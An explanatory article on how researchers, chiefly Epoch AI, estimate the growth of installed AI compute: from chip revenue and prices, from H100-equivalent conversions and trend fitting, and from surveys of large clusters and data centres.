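# How fast is installed AI compute growing? How the estimates are made and what they share

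## What is counted and what a yearly growth factor means

Installed AI compute is the total computing power of the specialised chips that train and run AI models. No agency counts these chips. Chipmakers disclose only part of their sales, and the chips' owners often disclose nothing, so researchers estimate the total and its growth rate from indirect evidence such as company accounts, lists of large data centres and records of individual training runs. Most of the published estimates come from Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that keeps public databases on AI models, chips and data centres.

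Published figures for the growth of AI compute range from about 2.3× to about 5× a year, meaning that the quantity multiplies by that number every twelve months. In early 2025 Epoch AI estimated that computing power from the chips of Nvidia, the largest designer, was growing 2.3× a year. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) gives 2.5× for the leading machines. In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated 3.3× for the chips of all major designers. The November 2026 edition of Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard of headline figures, lists 2.5× for "new compute growth" and 5× for "training compute". These figures describe different things over different years, so it is hard to tell how far they disagree until the terms are clear.

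### Chips, clusters and number formats

An AI chip is a processor specialised for multiplying and adding large grids of numbers (matrix arithmetic), which makes up most of the computation in training or running a neural network. The best-known families are Nvidia's data-centre GPUs (graphics processing units), Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. One such chip draws around 1,000 watts at full load, according to figures in Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*.

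A cluster is a group of AI chips on one site, networked so they can work on one job. Pilz and colleagues use the term AI supercomputer for much the same thing, and require it to be on one contiguous campus. The largest in their data in March 2025 was xAI's Colossus in Memphis, Tennessee, which had 200,000 chips.

Engineers state a chip's speed in FLOP/s, floating-point operations per second. One operation is a single addition or multiplication of decimal numbers. The speed depends on the number format, which sets how many bits (zeros and ones) the chip uses to store each number. A 16-bit number is more precise than an 8-bit one, but it takes twice the storage and more work to process. As a rough rule, halving the bits doubles the speed. Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, has a rated speed of 1,979 trillion operations a second at 8 bits and about half that at 16. Over the past decade, the usual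 formats in AI have shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4. A figure in FLOP/s is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the format, because the same chips can have two rated speeds, one double the other.

Because raw FLOP/s figures are also unwieldy, many estimates use a reference chip instead. They express computing power in H100-equivalents, calculated by dividing a chip's rated speed by that of one H100 at a stated number format. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database of chip deliveries, uses 8-bit speeds because large AI companies now use 8-bit formats widely. Google's TPU v7 performs about 2.3 times as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100, so a million of them make 2.3 million H100-equivalents. An A100, the Nvidia generation before the H100, is about 0.32 H100-equivalents, and the later B200 is about 2.5. These figures are based on rated speeds, and the speeds chips achieve in practice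 can be quite different.

Chip counts and H100-equivalents are easy to confuse, especially because the two totals were about equal at the end of 2025. By then, the five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million chips, with the combined computing power of about 20 million H100s. The totals matched because weaker chips happened to offset stronger ones, and they will diverge as stronger generations make up a larger share of the chips.

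### Four quantities under one name

Installed compute is a stock, the total computing power of all AI chips in existence at a given date, minus retired chips where the estimators model retirement. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates this stock at 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, though that figure counts every chip sold, including some not yet installed.

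Compute additions are a flow, the computing power of the AI chips that makers sell or deliver in one quarter or one year. Epoch AI's chip-by-chip estimates, published in January 2026, add up to about 3.9 million H100-equivalents for the third quarter of 2025.

A stock can grow at a very different rate from the flow that feeds it. Suppose someone owns 100 books and buys 10 in the first year, 20 in the second and 40 in the third. Their purchases double every year, but their collection goes from 110 to 130 to 170 books, growing only 1.18× and then 1.31×. If someone else starts with no books and buys 10 every year, their purchases don't grow, but their collection doubles in the second year.

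Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, and that the amount added that year was 2.7 times the amount added in 2024. For a stock to triple in a year, additions must equal twice what existed at the start, so by that estimate about two-thirds of the AI compute in place at the end of 2025 was less than a year old.

Published descriptions do not always distinguish stocks from flows. The January 2026 figure of 3.3× is described as growth in "total available computing capacity", which is a stock. Epoch AI fitted the trend to the computing power sold in each quarter, which is a flow, so the figure belongs with the estimates of compute additions.

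Leading-cluster compute is the computing power of the largest cluster or clusters known at a given date. It measures only the biggest machine available for a single job, so if companies built many mid-sized clusters, installed compute would rise sharply while leading-cluster compute stayed the same. A related measure is the size of the largest data centre. In November 2026 that was Colossus 2, also in Memphis, with an estimated 1.5 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI warns against treating the largest data centre and the largest training cluster as the same thing, because an owner may split one site among several jobs and, more rarely, a network may join several sites into one cluster.

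Training compute is the total number of operations used to train one model, measured in FLOP rather than FLOP/s. Epoch AI estimates that training xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Colossus, as it stood in March 2025, had a rated 16-bit speed of 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s. At that speed, a run of that size would take 2.5 million seconds, or 29 days. Real runs take longer because they fall short of the rated speed. A developer can double training compute by doubling the cluster or by running the same cluster for twice as long, so of the four quantities, training compute is the least closely tied to the number of chips that exist.

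### Growth factors and doubling times

A yearly growth factor is a quantity divided by its value one year earlier. In the same January 2026 estimates from Epoch AI, additions rose from about 1.36 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2024 to 3.9 million a year later, a growth factor of 2.9×. That is a rise of 190%, not 290%, because a growth factor of 1× means no change.

If a quantity starts at Q₀ and has a constant growth factor g, then after t years it stands at

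Q(t) = Q₀ × gᵗ

The doubling time is the number of months after which Q(t) reaches twice Q₀. Setting gᵗ = 2 and solving for t gives t = ln 2 / ln g in years, where ln is the natural logarithm, and hence

doubling time in months = 12 × ln 2 / ln g

For g = 2.3 this is 12 × 0.693 / 0.833, or 10 months. The other growth factors work out in the same way:

| Growth factor | ln g | Doubling time | Growth over four years |
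|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3× | 0.833 | 10.0 months | 28× |
| 2.5× | 0.916 | 9.1 months | 39× |
| 3.3× | 1.194 | 7.0 months | 119× |
| 5× | 1.609 | 5.2 months | 625× |

The difference between doubling every ten months and doubling every seven becomes large over four years. Starting from the 20 million H100-equivalents of late 2025, growth of 2.3× a year would lead to about 560 million by the end of 2029, growth of 2.5× to about 780 million, and growth of 3.3× to nearly 2.4 billion. The highest total is more than four times the lowest, and if chip efficiency were the same in each case, electricity use would differ by the same multiple. Anyone planning power stations or estimating how much AI the world will be able to run needs to know which growth factor applies to the stock.

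When a total is the product of two quantities, its growth factor is also the product of theirs. Pilz and colleagues found that the number of chips in leading clusters and the speed per chip each grew 1.6× a year. The product is 2.56×, which matches their 2.5× up to rounding. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, a background paper for a 2025 scenario of AI development, projects the world's stock in the same way. It multiplies 1.35× for chip efficiency by 1.65× for the number of chips produced to get roughly 2.25× a year until the end of 2027. Unlike the other figures here, which measure past growth, this one is a forecast.

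### How a trend is fitted

Real data never grow by exactly the same factor every year, so researchers need a way to get one number out of an uneven series. The standard method is log-linear regression. Taking logarithms turns repeated multiplication into repeated addition:

log Q(t) = log Q₀ + t × log g

Steady exponential growth is a straight line on a logarithmic scale, and its slope is log g. The researcher takes the logarithm of every data point, draws the straight line that fits the points best (usually the one with the smallest sum of squared vertical distances), and converts its slope back into a growth factor by undoing the logarithm.

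The record sizes of the largest data centre make a short example. The series from Epoch AI has nine successive records, from 80,000 H100-equivalents in August 2024 through 200,000 in February 2025 and 370,000 that October to 760,000 in late May 2026. In base-10 logarithms the first of these is 4.90 and the last 5.88. The best straight line through all nine rises by 0.515 a year, and 10 to the power 0.515 is 3.3, which is the growth factor that Epoch AI published. (Some sources leave the slope as it is and call it "orders of magnitude per year", or OOMs. A growth factor of 2.5× is 0.40 OOMs a year.)

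Comparing only the first and last values would make little difference for the data centres, since those two points give about 3.5× a year. In other series it matters much more. Colossus in March 2025 had more than 50 times the computing power of Summit, the machine at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States that led the field at the start of 2019. Spread over those six years, a factor of 50 is only about 1.9× a year. But Summit was one of several early machines that stood well above the later trend. The line that Pilz and colleagues fitted through 57 clusters, each among the world's ten largest when it started up, depends less on any single machine and gives 2.5× a year.

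Fitting a straight line means assuming that the growth factor stayed constant for the whole period. If growth changed partway, the slope is a kind of average that may not match any actual year. This matters for compute additions, which Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 grew roughly 6× in 2023 and about 2.5× a year since 2024.

Estimators usually publish a growth factor with a 90% interval, the range that they give a 90% chance of containing the true value, under their assumptions. For the 3.3× growth in quarterly chip sales, the interval is 2.7× to 4.1×. Such an interval mainly reflects how widely the points scatter around the line. Because the line is fitted to logarithms, overestimating every point by 20% moves the whole line up but leaves its slope the same, so a poor estimate of the level can still yield a good growth factor. If the overestimate grows over time, from nothing in the first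 year to 50% in the last, the slope comes out too steep. The points may still lie close to the line, in which case the interval will be narrow but miss the true growth factor.

### The main published estimates

The table shows 90% intervals in brackets where the publisher gives them. The range for the largest data centre comes from simulations, and its publisher offers it only as an illustration.

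| Quantity | Period | Growth factor per year | Publisher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installed compute, Nvidia chips only | 2019–2024 | 2.3× (2.2–2.5) | Epoch AI, early 2025 |
| Installed compute, world | 2025 only | about 3× | Epoch AI, May 2026 |
| Installed compute, world (forecast) | 2025–2027 | 2.25× | AI 2027, 2025 |
| Compute additions, major chip designers | 2022–2025 | 3.3× (2.7–4.1) | Epoch AI, January 2026 |
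| Compute additions, major chip designers | since 2024 | 2.5× | Epoch AI, October 2026 |
| Leading-cluster compute, ten largest clusters | 2019–early 2025 | 2.5× (2.4–2.7) | Pilz and colleagues, April 2025 |
| Largest single data centre | August 2024–May 2026 | 3.3× (2.3–5.1) | Epoch AI, June 2026 |
| Training compute, ten largest models at each date | 2018–May 2024 | 4.2× (3.6–4.9) | Epoch AI, 2024 |
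| Training compute, frontier language models | since 2020 | 5× (4–6) | Epoch AI, 2026 |

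## Counting chips from company revenue

Epoch AI's figures for compute additions and for the world's installed compute both start from AI Chip Sales, its database of chip deliveries. Where it can, Epoch AI estimates the number of chips sold by dividing the revenue that chipmakers publish each quarter by the chip prices that journalists and analysts report. The database covers six designers: Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and the Chinese companies Huawei and Cambricon. The evidence is best for Nvidia, whose chips provide over 60% of the computing power.

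For each chip model in each quarter, the calculation has two steps:

chips = revenue from AI chips × this model's share of that revenue ÷ its average price

H100-equivalents = chips × H100-equivalents per chip

The shares of all the models make up the product mix. Adding up the chips of every model gives a maker's total for the quarter, and adding those totals across makers and quarters gives a running total for the world. Revenue comes from company accounts, and the H100-equivalents per chip come from the rated 8-bit speeds on specification sheets. Most of the uncertainty comes from the shares and prices, because Epoch AI estimates most of them.

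### A worked example: Nvidia's fiscal 2025

Nvidia's fiscal 2025 ended on 26 January 2025, so it nearly matches calendar year 2024. The company reported $115.3 billion of data-centre revenue, of which $102.3 billion came from "Compute" (chips and servers) and the rest from networking equipment. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the guide to how the database works, puts the share of Compute revenue from software and cloud rental at 1–4%. Subtracting 3% leaves about $99.2 billion for hardware.

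The next step is to split this sum between chip models. Nvidia doesn't publish a breakdown, but its executives often describe one in their quarterly earnings commentary. They reported $11 billion of revenue in the last quarter of the year from Blackwell, then the newest generation. About 13% of the total, or $12.9 billion, came from the H20, a much weaker chip that Nvidia designed for China to comply with US export rules. Epoch AI infers that share mainly from China's share of Nvidia's revenue. The remaining $75.3 billion came from two Hopper-generation chips, the H100 and the H200, a version with more memory and the same rated speed.

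For 2024, Epoch AI assumes an average Hopper price of $25,000 to $32,000, with a central value of $28,200. Dividing gives about 2.7 million chips at the central price, 3.0 million at the lowest and 2.4 million at the highest. The whole year works out as follows:

| Chip | Revenue | Average price | Chips | H100-equivalents per chip | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 and H200 | $75.3 billion | $28,200 | 2.67 million | 1 | 2.67 million |
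| H20 | $12.9 billion | $12,200 | 1.06 million | 0.15 | 0.16 million |
| B200 (Blackwell) | $11.0 billion | $37,000 | 0.30 million | 2.5 | 0.75 million |
| Total | $99.2 billion | | 4.0 million | | 3.6 million |

This is a simplified version of Epoch AI's quarter-by-quarter method, but the result is close to the published one. The chip-by-chip table in Epoch AI's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* lists 2.67 million H100s and H200s for the four quarters of 2024. It lists only 0.2 million B200s by the end of December, because part of Nvidia's last fiscal quarter fell in January 2025. To convert fiscal quarters into calendar quarters, Epoch AI assumes that sales ran at a constant rate within each fiscal quarter. Sales of a new chip rise from week to week, so this assumption dates some deliveries slightly too early.

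Epoch AI also makes some simplifications of its own. It groups the H200 with the H100 and the weaker B100 with the B200, because Nvidia has never reported their sales separately. It also assumes no sales of the L40, a cheaper data-centre chip from 2023, so any L40 revenue is counted as Hopper revenue. One analyst had forecast $2 billion to $3 billion of L40 sales for 2023.

### What Nvidia's chips cost

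Reported prices for the H100 vary widely. In March 2024, CNBC reported that analysts generally put the price between $25,000 and $40,000. Six months later, SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, told the *Financial Times* that Nvidia was selling H100s for $20,000 to $23,000 after recent price cuts. Part of the gap arises because some prices are for the chip alone, while others are one eighth of the price of a complete eight-chip server, including its processor, memory and case.

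By one estimate, a complete H100 server sells for 38% more than the eight chips inside it. If Nvidia sold only complete servers, dividing its revenue by the price of a bare chip would overcount the chips by 38%. The real error should be much smaller, since companies such as Dell and Supermicro assemble most of the servers. A 2023 estimate put complete servers at 20% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, and from that Epoch AI concludes that parts other than the chips bring in less than 10% of it. Epoch AI sets its Hopper prices somewhat above the lowest reports and makes the price ranges wide enough to cover the uncertainty, rather than modelling the server premium separately.

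The premium is harder to account for with Blackwell, because Nvidia's customers mostly buy these chips in racks of 72. Published estimates for a rack of the first Blackwell version range from $2.6 million to $3.5 million, or $36,000 to $49,000 per chip. Those prices include networking equipment, which Nvidia books as separate revenue, and some parts that other companies supply. After allowing for both, Epoch AI estimated $35,000 to $40,000 per chip, then widened the range to $33,000 to $42,000, which it calls "somewhat unprincipled". It adds 10–20% for the B300, the mid-2025 upgrade.

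Epoch AI's *Changelog* also records a correction to the Hopper prices. In January 2026, Epoch AI found that its code had used higher prices for 2024 and 2025 than intended. Fixing the bug lowered the prices, which raised the estimated number of chips above the number Nvidia had disclosed. Epoch AI then raised its price assumptions slightly, and the Hopper total returned almost to its original value. The Hopper price is therefore partly fitted to Nvidia's own count. This makes the Hopper total more reliable, but Nvidia's count is no longer a fully independent check on it.

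### Google's TPUs

Google doesn't sell most of its TPUs, so its accounts show no revenue from those chips. It buys them from Broadcom, a chip company that turns Google's designs into finished products and places the orders with the manufacturer, TSMC. Epoch AI therefore estimates the number of TPUs from Broadcom's revenue.

Broadcom's revenue from AI semiconductors was $12.2 billion in fiscal 2024. Its executives have said that custom AI chips make up 65–70% of this and networking chips the rest, which puts custom chip revenue at $8 billion to $8.5 billion. Broadcom's main customers for custom chips were Google and Meta. Meta reported spending about $1 billion with the company that year, which leaves $7 billion to $7.5 billion from Google. For 2025, the same steps give about $13 billion for all custom chips, of which Epoch AI attributes roughly $12 billion to Google.

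Nobody publishes the price of a TPU, so Epoch AI builds one up from the cost of the parts: the processor die, the memory stacked beside it, the packaging that joins the two, and the power and circuit-board components. It then adds Broadcom's profit. If the gross margin is m, the share of the price that remains after production costs, then

price = production cost ÷ (1 − m)

At a margin of 60%, a chip that costs $1,000 to make sells for $2,500. Epoch AI considers anything from 50% to 65% plausible. The same chip would sell for $2,000 at a 50% margin and $2,860 at 65%, so Google's money buys over 40% more chips at the lower margin than at the higher one. For the TPU v6e, the main model of 2025, Epoch AI estimates a central price of $4,100, based on production costs of $1,600 to $1,900. An outside research firm had put the price at $4,000. Estimates for the newer v7 differ more. Epoch AI estimates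 $12,000, and outside figures range from $8,000 to $13,000.

The product mix is the weakest input for TPUs. Google announces when a new model becomes available but not how many it orders, and Epoch AI relies heavily on conversations with TPU experts and analysts. The models also differ enormously in how much computing power they provide for the money. Multiplying out the prices and rated speeds that Epoch AI uses gives these amounts:

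| Chip | Average price | H100-equivalents per chip | H100-equivalents per $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | $12,200 | 0.15 | 12,000 |
| Nvidia H100/H200 | $28,200 | 1 | 35,000 |
| Nvidia B200 | $37,000 | 2.5 | 68,000 |
| Google TPU v5e | $2,700 | 0.20 | 74,000 |
| Google TPU v5p | $6,000 | 0.46 | 77,000 |
| Google TPU v7 | $12,000 | 2.33 | 194,000 |
| Google TPU v6e | $4,100 | 0.93 | 226,000 |

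(The TPU prices are what Google pays Broadcom for the chip module, so they leave out Google's own design costs and don't compare directly with Nvidia's.)

A billion dollars of v6e chips has three times the computing power of a billion dollars of v5e chips. If Epoch AI dates the switch a few months too late, its estimate of spending will still be right, but its estimate of computing power will be much too low. In late January 2026, after feedback from experts, Epoch AI corrected a similar error in its first release by moving the transitions between TPU generations. It also slightly lowered the margins it assumed. Its estimates rose by 3% for total TPU spending, 5% for the number of chips and 36% for their computing power.

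Nvidia's total is less prone to this kind of error because its executives say more about the mix of chips sold. If $5 billion of the Hopper revenue in the worked example had come from Blackwell, the year's total would rise by about 165,000 H100-equivalents, or 5%.

Isolating Google's share of Broadcom's revenue is also getting harder. In 2024 it took a single subtraction of about $1 billion. By September 2026, according to Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4*, Broadcom was increasing shipments of TPUs for Google and Anthropic and of separate custom chips for OpenAI and Meta. It expected $21.7 billion of AI chip revenue in the following quarter, more than in all of fiscal 2025. Anyone counting TPUs now has to subtract the revenue from the OpenAI and Meta chips first, and the sums involved are much larger.

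### The smaller makers

AMD, Amazon and Huawei together account for 13% of the total in Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*, a chart for the fourth quarter of 2025. In H100-equivalents, the chart gives Nvidia 2.96 million, Google 976,000, AMD 226,000, Amazon 221,000 and Huawei 132,000. A 50% error in all three of the smallest figures would change the quarter's total by less than 7%.

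AMD reports revenue from its Instinct AI chips together with revenue from its ordinary server processors. Epoch AI separates the two using AMD's statements that Instinct revenue passed $5 billion in 2024 and that revenue from the MI300 series first passed $1 billion in the second quarter of that year. It fills in the other quarters by assuming a steady rise, from about $0.7 billion in the first quarter to $1.8 billion in the fourth. Less information is available for 2025, when US export controls and weak demand for one model cut sales for half a year. Epoch AI estimates that Instinct made up between 40% and 53% of AMD's $4.34 billion data-centre revenue in the third quarter. Chip prices come from analysts and the press, and vary by customer. The range for the MI300X is $10,000 to $15,000, with Microsoft reportedly paying about $10,000.

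Epoch AI counts Amazon's Trainium chips without using revenue. Since March 2026 it has taken the number of Trainium2 chips, 1.4 million by the end of 2025, from Amazon's own disclosure. It spreads them over the quarters using growth rates it read off a SemiAnalysis chart of production. It leaves out the Trainium3, launched in December 2025, because it has little information about volumes. Estimates of the number of older Amazon chips in 2024 run from 200,000 to a million, but this uncertainty matters little because each chip has only about 30% of a Trainium2's rated speed.

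The Huawei figures combine other people's estimates. For 2024, most analysts agreed on 400,000 to 450,000 units of the Ascend 910B, though the *Financial Times* reported only 200,000. For 2025, they disagreed about both the total and the mix of chips. SemiAnalysis projected 152,000 of the 910B and 653,000 of the 910C, which is more than twice as fast, while the brokerage Bernstein expected 350,000 of each. The US Commerce Department put the total at 200,000, perhaps counting only chips that China could make without foreign parts. Epoch AI settled on 200,000 of the 910B and 600,000 of the 910C, close to SemiAnalysis's projection, because that firm's work is much more detailed.

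Cambricon is the only company that gives unit numbers in its annual report. It sold 117,436 chips of all kinds in 2025. About 7,200 of these were small chips for use outside data centres, based on revenue of 3.39 million yuan and an estimated price of 471 yuan each. That leaves roughly 110,000 of its AI chip, the Siyuan 590. Epoch AI can therefore reverse its usual calculation and divide revenue by the number of chips, which gives a price of 58,760 yuan (about $8,500) each. This is close to the market price of 60,000 to 80,000 yuan reported in the press in September 2025, so the count looks sound. At 0.26 H100-equivalents per chip, Cambricon's 2025 sales add about 29,000 H100-equivalents to a world total in the millions.

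### How Epoch AI gets its intervals

Most of the inputs are ranges, which Epoch AI combines by Monte Carlo sampling. A computer picks a random value for each uncertain input, such as a Hopper price of $26,900 and a software share of 2%, and calculates the number of chips. It repeats this many times with new random values. The published estimate is the median of the results, and the 90% interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile.

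Epoch AI samples prices from a log-normal distribution, in which values near the middle are the most likely. Errors are symmetrical as ratios, so a price at least 1.2 times the median is as likely as one at or below the median divided by 1.2. The central Hopper price is therefore $28,200, the geometric mean of the range, rather than the midpoint, $28,500.

For the third quarter of 2024, the method gives an estimate of 791,000 H100s and H200s, with an interval of 676,000 to 930,000. The top of the interval is 1.38 times the bottom. The price range alone would give a ratio of 1.28, and the other inputs add the rest. Intervals are wider for chips with less evidence. For the TPU v7, the interval for its first quarter, the third quarter of 2025, is 24,000 to 78,000. Epoch AI says a typical interval in the database spans a factor of about two.

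These intervals reflect Epoch AI's uncertainty about prices, mix, margins, and how much of a company's revenue comes from AI chips. They don't account for the possibility that a range itself is misplaced. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025), the first version of the method, estimated 2.5 million Trainium2 chips from the size of two Amazon data centres, with a plausible range of 2 million to 3 million. A few weeks later, Amazon disclosed a figure of 1.4 million, far below that range.

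Huawei's interval for 2025 also looks too narrow. It runs from 450,000 to 620,000 H100-equivalents, which excludes two published estimates. Bernstein's 350,000 chips of each kind would amount to only about 390,000 H100-equivalents, and the Commerce Department's figure to less than half of that. In its data table, Epoch AI calls its ranges for Huawei's unit numbers "relatively unprincipled" and advises against taking them too literally.

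Random errors partly cancel when quarters are added together, so the total is proportionally more certain than each quarter. But if Epoch AI's Hopper price is 10% too low, it is probably too low in every quarter of the year, and the total will be off by the same percentage as each quarter.

### The running total

Epoch AI opened the database to the public on 8 January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. Epoch AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, put cumulative capacity at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. Excluding servers and cooling, the chips would draw over 10 gigawatts at full load, about twice the average consumption of New York City. Epoch AI later raised the total to about 20 million H100-equivalents, with over 10 million sold in 2025.

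The increase comes mostly from filling in missing data for late 2025 rather than from new sales in 2026. In January, Nvidia's published accounts ran only to late October 2025, so most of the fourth quarter was missing. The table Epoch AI published at the end of that month adds up to 18 million, including about 0.8 million from the upward revision of TPUs. Completing the fourth quarter with figures from Voronoi, whose number for Huawei matches Epoch AI's exactly, adds 3.1 million. The correction to Trainium2 subtracts 0.7 million, which brings the sum to 20.5 million, in line with the later total.

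A trade-press report implies a much higher figure for mid-2026. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, wrote that the 60 or so sites in Epoch AI's data-centre database had a capacity of 12 million H100-equivalents in July, and that this was about 27% of the world's deployed AI compute. Dividing 12 million by 27% gives a world total of 44 million. But some of those sites were still under construction, and it isn't clear that the 12 million and the 27% refer to the same set of chips, so the 44 million is better treated as a loose upper figure than as a count. For comparison, if additions had grown at 2.5× a year from the 4.5 million of late 2025, the total would have reached about 33 million by the end of June 2026.

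The newest estimate for a single maker is firmer. In *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* (November 2026), Josh You of Epoch AI estimated that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, with the computing power of 2 million H100s. The January table lists about 780,000 TPUs for the same quarter of 2025, equivalent to only 0.8 million H100s, so almost all of the increase in computing power came from better chips.

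### From chips sold to chips in use

The total counts delivered chips, some of which are still waiting for a building, a power connection or installation. Because sales have grown so fast, even a short delay greatly reduces the share of chips that are running. If every chip took three months to start operating, none of the 4.5 million H100-equivalents delivered in the last quarter of 2025 would have been in use at the end of the year, and the working total would have been about 16 million. Nobody publishes the average delay. Chips from different makers are also counted at different stages. TPUs are counted when they leave production, while Amazon's disclosure may refer to chips already in operation.

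Epoch AI doesn't subtract retired chips either. It expects an AI chip to last three to six years, so some from 2022 may already be gone. Counting them raises the total only slightly, again because the stock has grown so quickly. The database's chips from 2022 and 2023 add up to 1.6 million H100-equivalents, so removing all of them would lower the total for the end of 2025 by only 8%. The database also leaves out chips from before 2022, and those from AMD, Amazon and Huawei from before 2024, which lowers the total slightly.

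The database also omits several makers, including Meta, Microsoft, Intel and the smaller specialists Cerebras, Groq and SambaNova. Meta said in March 2026 that it had deployed hundreds of thousands of its own MTIA chips, but most were probably early models with a small fraction of an H100's speed. Microsoft has published little about its Maia chip. Intel hoped to sell 200,000 to 250,000 of its Gaudi 3 chips in 2025, each roughly equal to an H100 on paper, and then wrote off $361 million of unsold stock. Epoch AI thinks the omitted makers' chips together provide less than 10% of the world's AI compute. It bases this on supplies of memory and packaging, on company research that it describes as fairly shallow, and on the argument that people in the industry would have noticed another maker the size of AMD. If the share were 10%, the total for the end of 2025 would be about 22 million instead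 of 20 million. The 10% limit applies to the market up to early 2026, and the omitted share has probably grown since, because Broadcom is increasing its shipments of custom chips for OpenAI and Meta.

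## Surveys of large clusters and data centres

Researchers can look for AI machines and work out what each one contains, instead of counting chips sold. Two such surveys are public. Pilz and colleagues searched the web for AI clusters and listed about 500 from 2019 to 2025. Three of the four researchers were affiliated with Epoch AI, which has since begun surveying data centres using satellite images and building permits. Both surveys miss much of the world's AI compute, so the researchers mainly report how fast the largest machines have grown.

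### How the cluster list came together

To find clusters, a program searched Google for phrases such as "AI supercomputer" and "H100 cluster", one 12-day window at a time, from January 2019 to early 2025. It found more than 20,000 web pages, and the language model GPT-4o extracted the name and chip count of any cluster they mentioned. This produced about 2,500 candidate clusters, which the researchers checked by hand. They also went through Epoch AI's records of trained models and the Top500, a ranking of supercomputers that owners enter voluntarily. Top500 entries often give the number of processor cores but not chips, so the researchers divided by the cores per chip. Two analysts searched in Chinese. The researchers keep their Chinese sources secret because some Chinese websites cited in earlier reports later lost their content or carried malware.

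To qualify, a system needed AI chips on one campus and at least 1% of the speed of the fastest AI machine at the time the system started up. In 2019 that machine was Summit, with the 16-bit speed of about 3,500 H100s, so a cluster equivalent to 35 H100s qualified. By March 2025 a new cluster needed the equivalent of 2,000 H100s. A fixed threshold would have excluded nearly everything from 2019 or included many minor clusters from 2024.

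The raw list had 825 entries. Pilz and colleagues removed 99 that fell outside the definition (mostly because they were too small), 92 possible duplicates, 36 that might be spread over several sites, 15 whose existence was doubtful and 113 that weren't running yet. Of the 470 that remained, 389 had started up since the beginning of 2019, and the growth trend is based on only 57 of those.

### What the top-ten rule measures

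Each of the 57 machines ranked in the world's top ten when it started up, and the regression includes it once, at that date. The fitted line therefore shows how quickly newcomers to the top ten, about nine a year, were getting bigger. Machines already running in January 2019, such as Summit, aren't among the 57, but they still counted in the ranking that determined whether a newcomer made the top ten.

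The record for the leading machine has grown much more erratically. In the paper's list of leading machines, it rose sevenfold between June 2019 and June 2024, or 1.5× a year, then eightfold in nine months, when Colossus took over from a Meta cluster of 24,576 H100s.

The top-ten trend of 2.5× a year combines annual increases of 1.6× in the number of chips and 1.6× in speed per chip. Most of the gain in speed per chip came from Nvidia's moves from the V100 to the A100 and then to the H100. By July 2024, the H100 made up over half of the listed computing power. AI chips in general improved by only 1.38× a year at 16-bit precision. Pilz and colleagues think speed per chip grew faster in leading clusters because their owners mostly buy leading chips.

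The leading company clusters grew 2.7× a year (2.5–2.9), while the leading public ones, which belong to governments and universities, grew 1.9× (1.6–2.2). If the two sectors had the same growth rate, a gap this wide would occur by chance only about 2% of the time. The public machines started out larger, so the combined trend begins with big government machines and ends with company ones. This probably makes the trend flatter, in which case the combined rate of 2.5× understates how fast companies were scaling up.

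The choice of number format also affects the estimates. The researchers used 16-bit speeds because 92% of the systems have one, and because they couldn't tell when developers began to use 8-bit formats widely for training. Rating each cluster by the fastest 32-, 16- or 8-bit format its chips support raises the company figure to 3.0× (2.8–3.3) but hardly changes the figure for all leading clusters.

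### From the largest machines to the total

The largest machines grow at the same rate as the total only if their share of the total stays constant. If the largest machine has computing power L and makes up a share s of all installed compute, the total is L ÷ s, and so

growth of the total = growth of L ÷ growth of s

In the later survey, for example, Epoch AI estimated that the largest data centre grew from 100,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 to 470,000 a year later, a factor of 4.7. Over the same year, the world's stock tripled, from roughly 6.7 million to 20 million. The largest site's share of the stock therefore rose from 1.5% to 2.35%, a factor of 1.57. Using the largest site's growth factor as an estimate for the total would have overstated it by that same factor.

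The cluster list also allows a rough estimate of growth in total computing power. *AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Rahman and colleagues, 2025), the dataset's web page, reports that the combined computing power of private clusters grew 2.7× a year and that of public ones 1.8×. Private clusters had about 40% of the listed computing power in 2019, so these rates imply that the whole list grew roughly 2.4× a year over six years, close to the 2.5× for the leading clusters.

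But the list's computing power grows at the same rate as the world's only if the list covers a constant share of it, and its share of China's changed. Pilz and colleagues compared their Chinese clusters with estimates of China's total 16-bit computing power from the market research firm IDC. In 2024, IDC's total grew 1.7×, while the Chinese clusters on the list grew 3.5× because coverage jumped from 10% to 20%. Over the four years from 2020 to 2024, coverage rose from 14% to 20%, so the growth rates were much closer, at 1.9× a year for the list and 1.8× for IDC. A change in coverage can badly distort the growth estimate for a single year, but it has less effect on the annual rate over a longer period.

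### Which clusters are missing

Pilz and colleagues estimate that they cover 10–20% of all AI supercomputer capacity as of early 2025. They get this by comparing the chips on their list with public estimates of chips produced and owned, and the results are very uneven:

| Group of chips | Share on the list |
|---|---|
| Meta's H100s | 43% |
| Microsoft's H100s | 14–25% |
| Google's H100s | 5% |
| H100s of Amazon, Apple and Tencent | 0% |
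| All H100s and H200s | about 20–35% |
| All AMD MI300s | 18% |
| All A100s | 8–16% |
| All Google TPUs | under 4% |
| All H20s | 0% |

Nvidia and AMD sell to many customers and have reason to advertise big installations. Google mostly used its TPUs itself and had little to gain from describing more than a few large clusters. Governments publish much more about their machines than companies do. The search method adds another bias, because its phrases named only the V100, A100 and H100. The difference between the H100 and the older A100 also matters outside this survey, since Epoch AI has used the list to split Nvidia's revenue between chip generations.

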